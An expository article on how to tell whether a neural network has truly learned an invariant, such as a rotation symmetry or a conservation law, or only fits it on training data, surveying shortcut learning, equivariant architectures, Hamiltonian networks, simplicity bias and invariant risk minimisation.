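# Detecting whether a model has internalised an invariant or merely fits it in distribution

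## What it means for a network to learn an invariant

An invariant is a quantity, relation or rule that stays fixed under a stated set of changes. For example, a molecule's energy does not depend on which way the molecule faces, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone flips it left to right. Many problems that neural networks are used for contain invariants like these. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers can enforce an invariant by building it into the network's structure, which guarantees that it holds for every setting of the weights. A network can also learn an invariant from examples, but then there is no guarantee that it holds.

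A network may obey a learned invariant on every example checked so far and break it on the next one. Researchers can study this most cleanly in fields such as vision, mechanics and chemistry, where they often know the true invariant and can check outputs against it. The same doubt applies to language models, because developers train them to follow rules and hold values but can test them in only a small fraction of the situations they will meet.

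### Symmetry, equivariance and conservation

A symmetry group is a set of reversible transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. For example, the rotations of a square tile by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group because doing any two in succession is the same as doing one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) give the formal conditions in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*: combining two members gives a member, how a chain of combinations is bracketed doesn't affect the result, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse.

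The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Under quarter turns, a handwritten 4 has an orbit of four pictures, and a circle centred on the page has an orbit of one.

A function f is invariant under a group if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the example of a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, which should return the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. Equivariance is the more general property:

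f(gx) = g f(x)

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input produces a matching transformation of its output. A program that draws boxes around the objects in an image should be equivariant, since the boxes should turn when the image turns. Inputs and outputs may differ in kind, so Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, write the condition as f(ρ₁(g)x) = ρ₂(g)f(x), where ρ₁(g) is the action of the transformation g on inputs and ρ₂(g) is its action on outputs. If ρ₂(g) leaves every output unchanged, the condition reduces to invariance.

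Newton's second law is equivariant under rotation. A body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass, so rotating every force rotates the acceleration by the same amount. Ordinary network components are not equivariant under rotation, as Lippmann and Hamprecht show with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the vector (1, 1) by a half turn and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0), whereas applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, −1).

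Whether a network should have a given invariance depends on the task. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in any of four orientations, but left out the digit 9 because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6.

A conserved quantity is an invariant for which the change is the passage of time. Energy is the standard case in physics. A simpler one appears in the SIR model of epidemics, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use as an example. The model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and moves them between these groups at the rates

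dS/dt = −β(I/N)S,  dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,  dR/dt = I/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D the average time for which a person stays infectious. The right-hand sides add up to zero, so S + I + R never changes. People move between the groups, and nobody enters or leaves the population.

Data are in distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution if they come from a source that differs in a stated way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on cows at the beach. For a network trained only on photographs of cows on grass, more photographs of that kind are in distribution and the beach photographs are out of distribution. Researchers usually test a network on a randomly held-out part of the collected data, so the test score measures only in-distribution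 performance.

### Two rules that agree on every training point

Suppose the task is to compute the squared distance of a point (x, y) from the origin, which is x² + y². This function is invariant under every rotation about the origin. Suppose also that all the training points lie on the line y = x.

The function 2xy fits these points as well as x² + y² does, because y equals x on the line and both functions equal 2x² there. Both give 2 at (1, 1) and 18 at (3, 3). Rotating (1, 1) clockwise by 45 degrees moves it to (√2, 0), where x² + y² is still 2, as the invariance requires, but 2xy is 0.

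A test set from the same line gives both functions a perfect score, however many points it contains. The difference between them is x² + y² − 2xy = (x − y)², which is zero on the diagonal and positive everywhere else. It follows that there are many more candidates than two. For any number c, the function

x² + y² − c(x − y)²

fits the training data exactly, and only c = 0 makes it rotation-invariant. One labelled example at (√2, 0) would settle the value of c. It would not settle the function, because someone could still add any multiple of y(x − y), which is zero on the diagonal and zero at (√2, 0) as well. The same trick works against any finite set of points, so finite data always leave many functions possible.

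The choice of transformation matters too. A half turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), where both functions equal 2. Because 2xy is invariant under half turns everywhere, someone who tested only half turns would find nothing wrong with it.

Since the data fit more than one candidate, which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kind of function a learning system tends to learn when its data leave several possible. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the score that training is meant to reduce) and the optimisation procedure. Engineers can also change the data. Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the examples. If the training set here included copies of each point at other angles, 2xy would no longer fit.

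### Shortcuts and underspecification

The problem became widely known through networks that scored well on tests and then failed in use. Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that gives the right answers in distribution but wrong ones outside it.

Their demonstration used a small network that sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of the same sort. On pictures without the link between position and category, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned to use position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original data, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Varying the size of the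 shapes would expose a network that counted pixels, but it might well miss one that relied on position. An out-of-distribution test can rule out an unintended rule only if that rule and the intended one give different answers on the test data.

The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia in the training data, so a network that ignored it would probably have scored lower on the standard test.

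D'Amour and colleagues described a different situation, in which the right rule would score just as well as the wrong ones, so nothing in training favours it. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mean accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, mean accuracy was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was about twenty times as large, at 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the clean images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

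That spread across copies distinguishes underspecification from a shortcut that the training data favour. If the data favoured one wrong rule, every copy should fail in roughly the same way. Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal that the data do not determine which rule the network learns, but it would not reveal a shortcut that every copy learns.

A model can respect an invariant exactly and still be badly wrong about what the invariant leaves open. In the epidemic model, almost everyone is still susceptible early in an outbreak, and infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Every such fit keeps S + I + R exactly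 constant, because the equations enforce it.

### Three meanings of "internalised"

People who say that a network has internalised an invariant may mean that it obeys the invariant on some stated domain wider than its training data (the behavioural sense), that its internal computation implements the invariant (the mechanistic sense), or that it uses the invariant when it learns something new (the learning sense). The strict sense combines the first two, requiring that the network obey the invariant beyond its training distribution because its computation implements it.

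A behavioural test transforms inputs from the stated domain and measures how far the outputs depart from what the symmetry requires. This departure is called the equivariance error, and Gruver and colleagues use the Lie derivative to compute a version of it for very small transformations. A low error proves little by itself, because a function that gives every input the same answer is invariant under every group. Kvinge and colleagues found that the predictions of networks with random, untrained weights changed less under rotation than those of trained networks, including networks designed to be rotation-equivariant. This is probably because an untrained network hardly responds to its input. The tester therefore also has to check that the network still distinguishes inputs that should get different outputs.

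Networks that perform equally well can use different mechanisms. Moskalev and colleagues compared a small network with rotation invariance built into its weights against one trained with data augmentation alone. Their accuracies on rotated digits were 94.6 and 94.0 percent, respectively. For each orientation of a digit, they made a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's decision, and then rotated the maps back to a common orientation. The built-in network's maps had a similarity of 1.00. The augmented network's maps scored 0.17, which suggests that it used separate features for each orientation and gave them all the same label. When they gradually blended pictures of clothing into the digits, the augmented network's invariance deteriorated quickly, even at slight blends, while the built-in network remained invariant.

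These networks were tiny, and saliency maps show a computation only indirectly, so the gap may be a different size in other systems. Kvinge and colleagues found that rotation invariance learned by convolutional networks (the standard design for images) did extend mildly to unfamiliar images. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) also shows theoretically that, for deep linear networks (a simplified class), augmentation and built-in constraints lead to the same best solutions when training minimises squared error.

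*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the sharpest separation of behaviour from mechanism. It studies networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every input it will receive. One network, which drew a nearly symmetric skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by the conventional method to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures were effectively identical, so no test of outputs on those pixels could tell the networks apart.

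The two networks differed greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, while in the trained one the two halves matched only at the final layer. When the experimenters varied single weights, the bred network mostly still drew symmetric skulls, with a taller or flatter mouth for instance, but almost any change to the trained network broke the symmetry incoherently. Kumar and colleagues argue that this matters because learning consists of changing weights, so a network that represents the symmetry once can build on it. This remains a hypothesis for large models. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) explores this by adding a term to the loss function that rewards regular internal patterns.

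A test of mechanism has to look inside the network, and finding the right quantity there is not enough. A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a probe may succeed on one part of the activations while the output depends entirely on another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates the claim that a representation forms from the claim that later computation uses it. To show that the network uses a representation, experimenters have to change it and see whether the output changes to match. Even a network that passes this kind of test can behave unreliably. Li and colleagues cite work on a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still relies on various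 brittle heuristics to make predictions.

Testing whether a network has learned an invariant also requires giving it a small new task that depends on the rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did almost perfectly on solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law. A linear probe on the original network could not have replaced this test, because several descriptions of the planets' state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe does not show which one the network relies on.

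## Building the invariant into the network

In the example with training points on the line y = x, suppose an engineer knows that the answer depends only on distance from the origin. The engineer can then rule out the shortcut 2xy before training by restricting which functions the network can compute.

### Invariant inputs

The simplest way to build rotation invariance into a network is to compute s = x² + y² and pass only s to the network. The output is then some function h(s) whatever the weights are, so rotating the point about the origin doesn't change it. For example, the points (1, 1) and (√2, 0) both have s = 2, so the network must give them the same output. The function 2xy equals 2 at the first point and 0 at the second, so the network can't represent it with any weights.

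The network still has to learn h. If every training point has s below 20, the data do not determine h(100), so the network may be badly wrong there, although its error will be the same at every angle.

For inputs made of several points, such as the atoms of a molecule, engineers can use distances and inner products. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so

(Ru)ᵀ(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv

Lippmann and Hamprecht describe this as the first approach to exact rotational invariance. A network built this way cannot pass directions, such as the way a bond points, from one atom's features to another's. The equation above also holds for reflections, so a network that receives only distances and inner products cannot tell a molecule from its mirror image, even if the task depends on the difference.

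### Averaging and standard poses

Group averaging turns any function f into an invariant one:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over every g in the group G

Here |G| is the number of transformations in the group. Replacing x with hx turns each term f(gx) into f(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh also runs through every member exactly once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order.

Under the four quarter turns, 2xy takes the values 2xy, −2xy, 2xy and −2xy. These average to zero everywhere, so the averaged function no longer fits the training data. But quarter turns leave the function x² + y² + (x² − y²)² unchanged, so averaging does too. This function fits the training data, because the last term is zero on the line y = x, but it gives 6 at (√2, 0) instead of 2. Averaging over quarter turns removes only the shortcuts that testing with quarter turns would detect. Averaging over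 more rotations takes more compute, since the network has to run once for each, and for a continuous group the average can only be approximate.

Canonicalisation rotates each input into a standard pose, then runs the main network only once. For a three-dimensional object, a rule or a small network computes three perpendicular axes from the object's shape. These axes form the rows of a matrix R, and the main network receives Rx instead of the original coordinates x. Rotating the object by Q rotates the axes with it, so R becomes RQᵀ and the network still receives RQᵀQx = Rx. If the output should be a vector, multiplying it by Rᵀ rotates it back to the original pose.

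The weakness of this method is that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the chosen pose. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of a near-perfect sphere with a tiny dent that determines one axis. Moving the dent barely changes the shape but can turn the axis through a large angle, which may abruptly change the network's output. They cite proofs that no rule for choosing the pose can be continuous in full generality.

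### Sharing weights across a group

An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and records a response at each position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the responses. Rotating the image does not simply rotate them, because the filter keeps its original orientation. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this by applying the same filter in every orientation as well as at every position:

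[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over the pixels y

Here f is the image, ψ is the filter, and g is a shift combined with a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees.

For example, suppose a filter has weight a on a pixel and weight b on its right-hand neighbour. Its rotated copies put b on the neighbour above, to the left and below. If the pixel has brightness 3 and its right, upper, left and lower neighbours have 5, 2, 0 and 1, the four responses are

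3a + 5b, 3a + 2b, 3a, 3a + b

A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the 5 to the top, the 2 to the left, the 0 to the bottom and the 1 to the right. The responses become

3a + b, 3a + 5b, 3a + 2b, 3a

This is the same list shifted by one place, whatever a and b are, so taking the largest of the four gives a number that the rotation doesn't change.

The general proof works the same way. Transforming the image by u replaces f(y) with f(u⁻¹y). Substituting y = uz then gives Σ f(z) ψ(g⁻¹uz), which is the original image's response at u⁻¹g. The transformation therefore only rearranges the responses. ReLU acts on each response separately, so it preserves equivariance here, although it breaks equivariance when applied to the coordinates of a vector. Later layers apply the same kind of convolution over both position and orientation.

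Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits in random orientations. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03 percent of them, and a group-convolutional network with about as many weights misclassified 2.28 percent. A third network, which took the largest response over the four orientations after every layer, misclassified 3.21 percent. They explain that features without an orientation cannot show whether the parts of a shape are in the right arrangement. It is therefore better to keep the layers equivariant and impose invariance only at the end.

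Implementation details can weaken the guarantee. *HexaConv* (2018) notes that convolutions are exactly equivariant to shifts only on an infinite plane. Image edges therefore break the symmetry. A layer that keeps every second position in each direction is equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels.

Memory and computing time also grow with the number of orientations, and three-dimensional space has few suitable finite groups of rotations. Many networks for three-dimensional data therefore use vectors as features and allow only operations that commute with rotation. For example, a layer may take a weighted sum of vectors, because w₁Rv₁ + w₂Rv₂ = R(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) for any weights and any rotation R.

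### Conserving a learned energy

Conservation laws need a different construction. A network that directly predicts how fast a system's position and momentum are changing makes small errors at each moment. These accumulate when it simulates the system, so the energy drifts. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, instead trained a network to output a single number H(q, p) from the position q and momentum p. The rates of change come from its derivatives, through Hamilton's equations:

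dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

By the chain rule, H then changes over time at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The network conserves H for any smooth function H, and so for every setting of the weights, apart from small errors from simulating in finite steps. Even an untrained network conserves its own H, which is then an arbitrary function, so the proof does not show that H is the true energy. Training makes H resemble the energy by matching the predicted rates of change to observed ones. Some models of atoms use a related idea and compute forces as gradients of a learned energy.

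Greydanus and colleagues compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one on a simulated mass on a frictionless spring. The test errors were almost identical, at 36 × 10⁻³ for the Hamiltonian network and 37 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary one. But when the researchers ran the models forward in time, the mean squared error in energy was 0.38 × 10⁻³ for the Hamiltonian network and 170 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary one.

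Later work reduced the data the method needs. The version in *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) estimates velocities from successive positions, and it kept the energy of a simulated pendulum much steadier than an ordinary network did. Most applications still involve systems with few variables, according to *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025).

### Hard constraints and penalties

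The methods above are hard constraints, since the network cannot violate them. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss function:

loss = prediction error + λ × (size of the violation)

Here λ sets the weight given to violations. A penalty works with any architecture, but the trained model may still violate the constraint where doing so lowers its prediction error. The penalty also applies only to the inputs used in training, so it doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds on others.

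Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, compared the two approaches on the diffusion equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. In their version no heat crosses the ends, so the total must stay fixed. The hard constraint corrects the network's predictions after it has made them. If μ is the list of predictions, G is the matrix that adds them up, and b is the required total, the corrected predictions are

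μ′ = μ − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹(Gμ − b)

Multiplying both sides by G gives Gμ′ = b, whatever the network predicted. For example, if predictions of 3, 4 and 5 should add up to 9, the formula subtracts 1 from each. Their own method, ProbConserv, makes larger corrections where the network's predicted variance is larger. If the third prediction had four times the variance of each of the others, the corrected predictions would be 2.5, 3.5 and 3.

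| Method | Conservation error (×10⁻³) | Prediction error (mean squared, ×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.71 |
| Penalty | 3.47 | 2.24 |
| Hard constraint, equal corrections | 0 | 1.37 |
| Hard constraint, ProbConserv | 0 | 1.55 |

These are averages over 50 runs. The differences in prediction error are uncertain, with standard errors between 0.33 and 0.78, but the differences in conservation error are clear. On a harder problem, with a sharp front moving through the material, the penalty made conservation worse than having no constraint. The comparison does not isolate the effect of making a constraint hard, because the penalty applied the differential equation at individual points, whereas the hard constraints applied directly to the total.

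A hard constraint that is true can also improve accuracy. The equal correction moves the predictions to the nearest set of values with the right total. Because the true solution also has that total, the correction cannot increase the squared error, and the error fell in all five cases that Hansen and colleagues report. ProbConserv measures distance differently, giving uncertain points less weight, so it can increase the ordinary squared error. In one case with a sharp front, the error rose from 7.67 to 10.4 (×10⁻⁴), and in another it fell from 5.38 to 1.89 (×10⁻³).

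*Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested a soft correction applied during generation by a diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise step by step. After each simulated time step, the program nudged the state to bring a separately learned energy back towards its starting value. On a pendulum, the predicted paths were accurate, with a mean squared error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the energy varied 36,000 times as much as in the true paths. The ratio is so large partly because energy in the reference simulation was almost perfectly constant. The standard deviation of the generated energy was only 0.023, though the simulations covered just one second of motion.

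### Built-in symmetry after training

If a symmetry holds for every setting of the weights, training cannot break it, provided the code implements the mathematics correctly. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tested this on small world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The models' layers combined vectors through weighted sums like those described above. After training on three-dimensional shapes with three optimisers, the models had an equivariance error of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to rounding error, while an ordinary network had an error of 0.665. A weight matrix that was equivariant at the start but free to change drifted away from equivariance during training.

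Wang trained networks on a limited range of orientations and tested them on rotated copies of held-out data to see whether performance carried over to unseen rotations. For the equivariant networks, the error in the worst unseen orientation was 1.00 times the error in the familiar ones. For ordinary networks, the median ratio was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three. On recordings of a real robot arm, the average error over random rotations was 1.000 times the error in familiar orientations for the equivariant network and 11.4 times for the ordinary one.

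The ratio of 1 follows from a proof. When the prediction and the correct answer rotate together, the distance between them stays the same. The measurement is therefore mainly a check on the code, and how badly the ordinary networks failed is more informative. Those networks were trained without data augmentation, and when Wang trained them on copies of the data covering the whole group, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. The robot test also rotated existing recordings, so it does not show that a real arm moves the same way in every orientation.

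An equivariant network's error can be the same in every orientation and still be high. In scenes with interacting objects, the ordinary network's error in familiar orientations was 0.07, compared with 0.30 for the equivariant network, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. The equivariant network did worse partly because its layers could not compute a cross product, which the interaction required. The cross product is itself equivariant under rotation, so the architecture had excluded a function with the right symmetry. Adding cross products lowered the error without breaking equivariance, but the ordinary network remained more accurate in familiar orientations.

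### When the symmetry is wrong or only approximate

A hard constraint makes a network less accurate if the system it models does not obey that constraint. Greydanus and colleagues also trained their networks on measurements of a real pendulum, which slowly loses energy to friction. The Hamiltonian network's test error was 6.0 × 10⁻³, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻³ for the ordinary network. They call this a fundamental limitation, because a network that conserves its learned energy exactly cannot represent friction.

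Enforcing a symmetry can help even when it holds only approximately. Objects in photographs usually appear upright, so image classification is not fully symmetric under quarter turns. Cohen and Welling nevertheless found that building symmetry under quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network reduced its error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 9.45 to 6.46 percent. This is probably because edges and textures appear in many orientations even when whole objects do not.

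Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, worked out when the trade becomes a bad one, for a case simple enough to solve. The inputs are d numbers arranged in a ring, and the task is to learn a linear map from n noisy examples. The true map is almost equivariant to shifts around the ring. It consists of an equivariant part of size 1 and a part of size ε that breaks the symmetry. An unconstrained map has d² weights to estimate, and an equivariant map has only d. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, their expected errors are approximately

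equivariant: ε² + σ²d/n,  unconstrained: σ²d²/n

More data reduce the second error towards zero, but the first never falls below ε². The two are equal at

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε²

The equivariant map is more accurate than the unconstrained map below this number of examples and less accurate above it. With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3,300 examples, and the measured crossover was 3,357. If the symmetry is exact, ε is zero and the equivariant map is never less accurate.

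The formula assumes linear maps, a ring of shifts, independent Gaussian inputs and equally noisy outputs. Mohammad and colleagues also proved that enforcing only some of the shifts is never the best choice, but the proof also assumes that the symmetry-breaking part has no particular structure. When they made the map closer to equivariant under shifts of three places than under single shifts, enforcing only some of the shifts was best between about 80 and 2,500 examples.

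A small test with nonlinear two-layer networks also showed a crossover, with the equivariant network more accurate at 800 examples and less accurate at 3,200 when ε = 0.4. The researchers chose ε themselves in all these experiments. Applying the formula to a real dataset would first require estimating how far the task departs from the symmetry, and Mohammad and colleagues describe that estimation as an open problem.

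## When training finds the rule and when it finds a shortcut

With no built-in constraint, a network trained on points from the line y = x could learn either x² + y² or the shortcut 2xy. The outcome depends on which function training reaches more easily and on whether the data include examples that rule out the shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by the usual methods tend to learn the simplest feature that separates the training examples, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this tendency using datasets in which several features each predict the label but need boundaries of different complexity. It defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. A feature whose positive values mean one class and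 negative values the other needs only one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

One way to test whether a trained network used a feature is to replace that feature's values in the test examples with values drawn at random from other examples. This breaks the feature's link to the label. If accuracy on a balanced two-class task then falls to 50 percent, which is chance, the network depended on that feature. If the outputs stay the same, the network did not use it.

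The networks used only the simplest feature, even when the data contained 249 complex features that predicted the label equally well. With the simple feature removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent accuracy, so they had had enough capacity and data to learn them before. In another test, each image stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, with every 0 paired with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit alone. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, although one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

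Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the label better. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95 percent on the test set. A wide search over training settings did not change this. Two common remedies, combining the predictions of several networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, also failed on these datasets.

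Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a small network whose inputs include one simple and one three-band feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. Real images rarely separate into features this cleanly, so the bias may be weaker in practice. The bias helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, but it is dangerous when a simpler feature happens to agree with the intended one during training. Goal misgeneralisation can arise in the same way in systems trained to pursue a goal. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also do harm without any obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is harder for the model than another.

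### Coloured digits and invariant risk minimisation

One way to expose a shortcut is to collect data under several conditions. The link between cows and grass may be stronger in photographs from one country than another, but the link between cows and their shape should be the same in both. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data, which discards the record of which condition each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the datasets separate, as "environments", and training the network to use only relationships that hold equally in all of them.

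"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a network that recognised every digit would be right only 75 percent of the time. Colour matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent in the test environment.

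| Training method | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy in the test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Colour was both the simpler and the better predictor in training, so any method that only minimises training error should use it. A model trained the ordinary way did use colour, and it scored far below chance when the relationship between colour and label reversed.

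*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version of the problem that shows why separate environments help. The label, the digit's class and the colour are each +1 or −1. When the digit's class is +1, the average label is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in every environment. When the colour is +1, the average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in one training environment and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the other. A single classifier based on the digit can therefore be optimal in both environments, but one based on colour cannot. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

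Checking this condition exactly is too expensive for a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

loss = Σ R(f) + λ Σ (dR(wf)/dw at w = 1)²

Here f is the network's output, R is its error in one environment, and both sums run over the environments. The penalty measures only whether scaling every output by the same number w would reduce the error. For squared error, the penalty is zero when the average of f² equals the average of f times the label.

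A function that uses the shortcut can satisfy this weaker condition. Kamath and colleagues considered digits that disagree with the label 10 percent of the time and colours that disagree 20 percent of the time in one environment and 25 percent in the other. The exact method outputs 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the digit alone. The penalty is also zero for a function whose output has the sign the digit indicates, but a magnitude of 0.956 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.294 when it does not. That function has a lower training error, so the practical method selects it. It satisfies the condition whatever the colour's error rate is, so adding more environments of this kind cannot rule it out. When the colour disagreed with the label 90 percent of the time, the function's error was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the exact method. All three functions still picked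 the class that the digit indicated, so the extra error came from misplaced confidence.

Other tests of invariant risk minimisation were also discouraging. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), it did no better than ordinary training on a modified set of coloured digits, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared it with a proposed replacement on two further variants. On one, the test loss was 0.73 for ordinary training and either 0.47 or 0.69 for invariant risk minimisation, depending on the optimisation method. A loss of 0.69 is what a model gets by answering 50–50 every time. The replacement reached 0.29, but its best result on the other variant was 0.64, little better than guessing. Kamath and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training with data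 augmentation matched the best results of methods designed for new environments.

The idea behind the method is sound, but it needs environments in which the shortcut's reliability varies. If colour had matched the label 85 percent of the time in both training environments, no method could have identified colour as the shortcut from the data alone.

### Whether a symmetry carries over between classes

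Data can also show a symmetry fully for some classes and only partly for others, just as a child sees toys from every side but rarely sees a wardrobe upside down. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks carry the symmetry over from the fully shown classes to the partly shown ones. They trained networks on handwritten digits in eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, but left out the upright images of one digit and then tested on those.

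A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on the training data, but much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) did not help, so the networks showed no sign of the delayed generalisation that researchers have seen in networks trained on modular addition. Accuracy rose gradually as the training set included more angles.

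Their explanation uses a theoretical limit in which each layer has infinitely many neurons. In this limit, training is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity, called the kernel, before training begins.

Suppose object A has the label +1 and object B the label −1, and the data contain each object in N poses. Arrange the 2N images in a ring, alternating between A and B, and assume that the similarity of two images depends only on the number of steps between them. Leave out image i and predict its label from the others. If K is the matrix of similarities between all the images and y is the list of their labels, a standard identity gives the size of the error as

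|(K⁻¹y)ᵢ| / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Because of the ring structure, the eigenvectors of K are waves around the ring. The labels +1, −1, +1, … are the fastest possible wave, so K⁻¹ simply divides them by the corresponding eigenvalue, λ_N. Each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues. The error is therefore

(1/λ_N) / average(1/λ)

An error below 1 leaves the prediction on the correct side of zero.

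The smallest case has two objects, each in two poses. Let an image have similarity 1 with itself, s with the other pose of the same object, and r with each pose of the other object. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2r + s, 1 − s (twice) and 1 − 2r + s. λ_N is the last of these. If s = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the error is 0.67 and the missing image gets the right label. If s = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the error is 2.51 and the image gets the wrong label.

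This calculation uses only similarities between images, so training on object B in every pose does not make the network any more likely to treat A's poses as equivalent. According to Perin and Deny, the network labels the missing pose correctly when the classes are far enough apart or the poses are close enough together, because the pose's nearest neighbours then mostly have the correct label. With many angles in the training data, the network can interpolate between neighbouring poses without having learned that rotation doesn't change the label.

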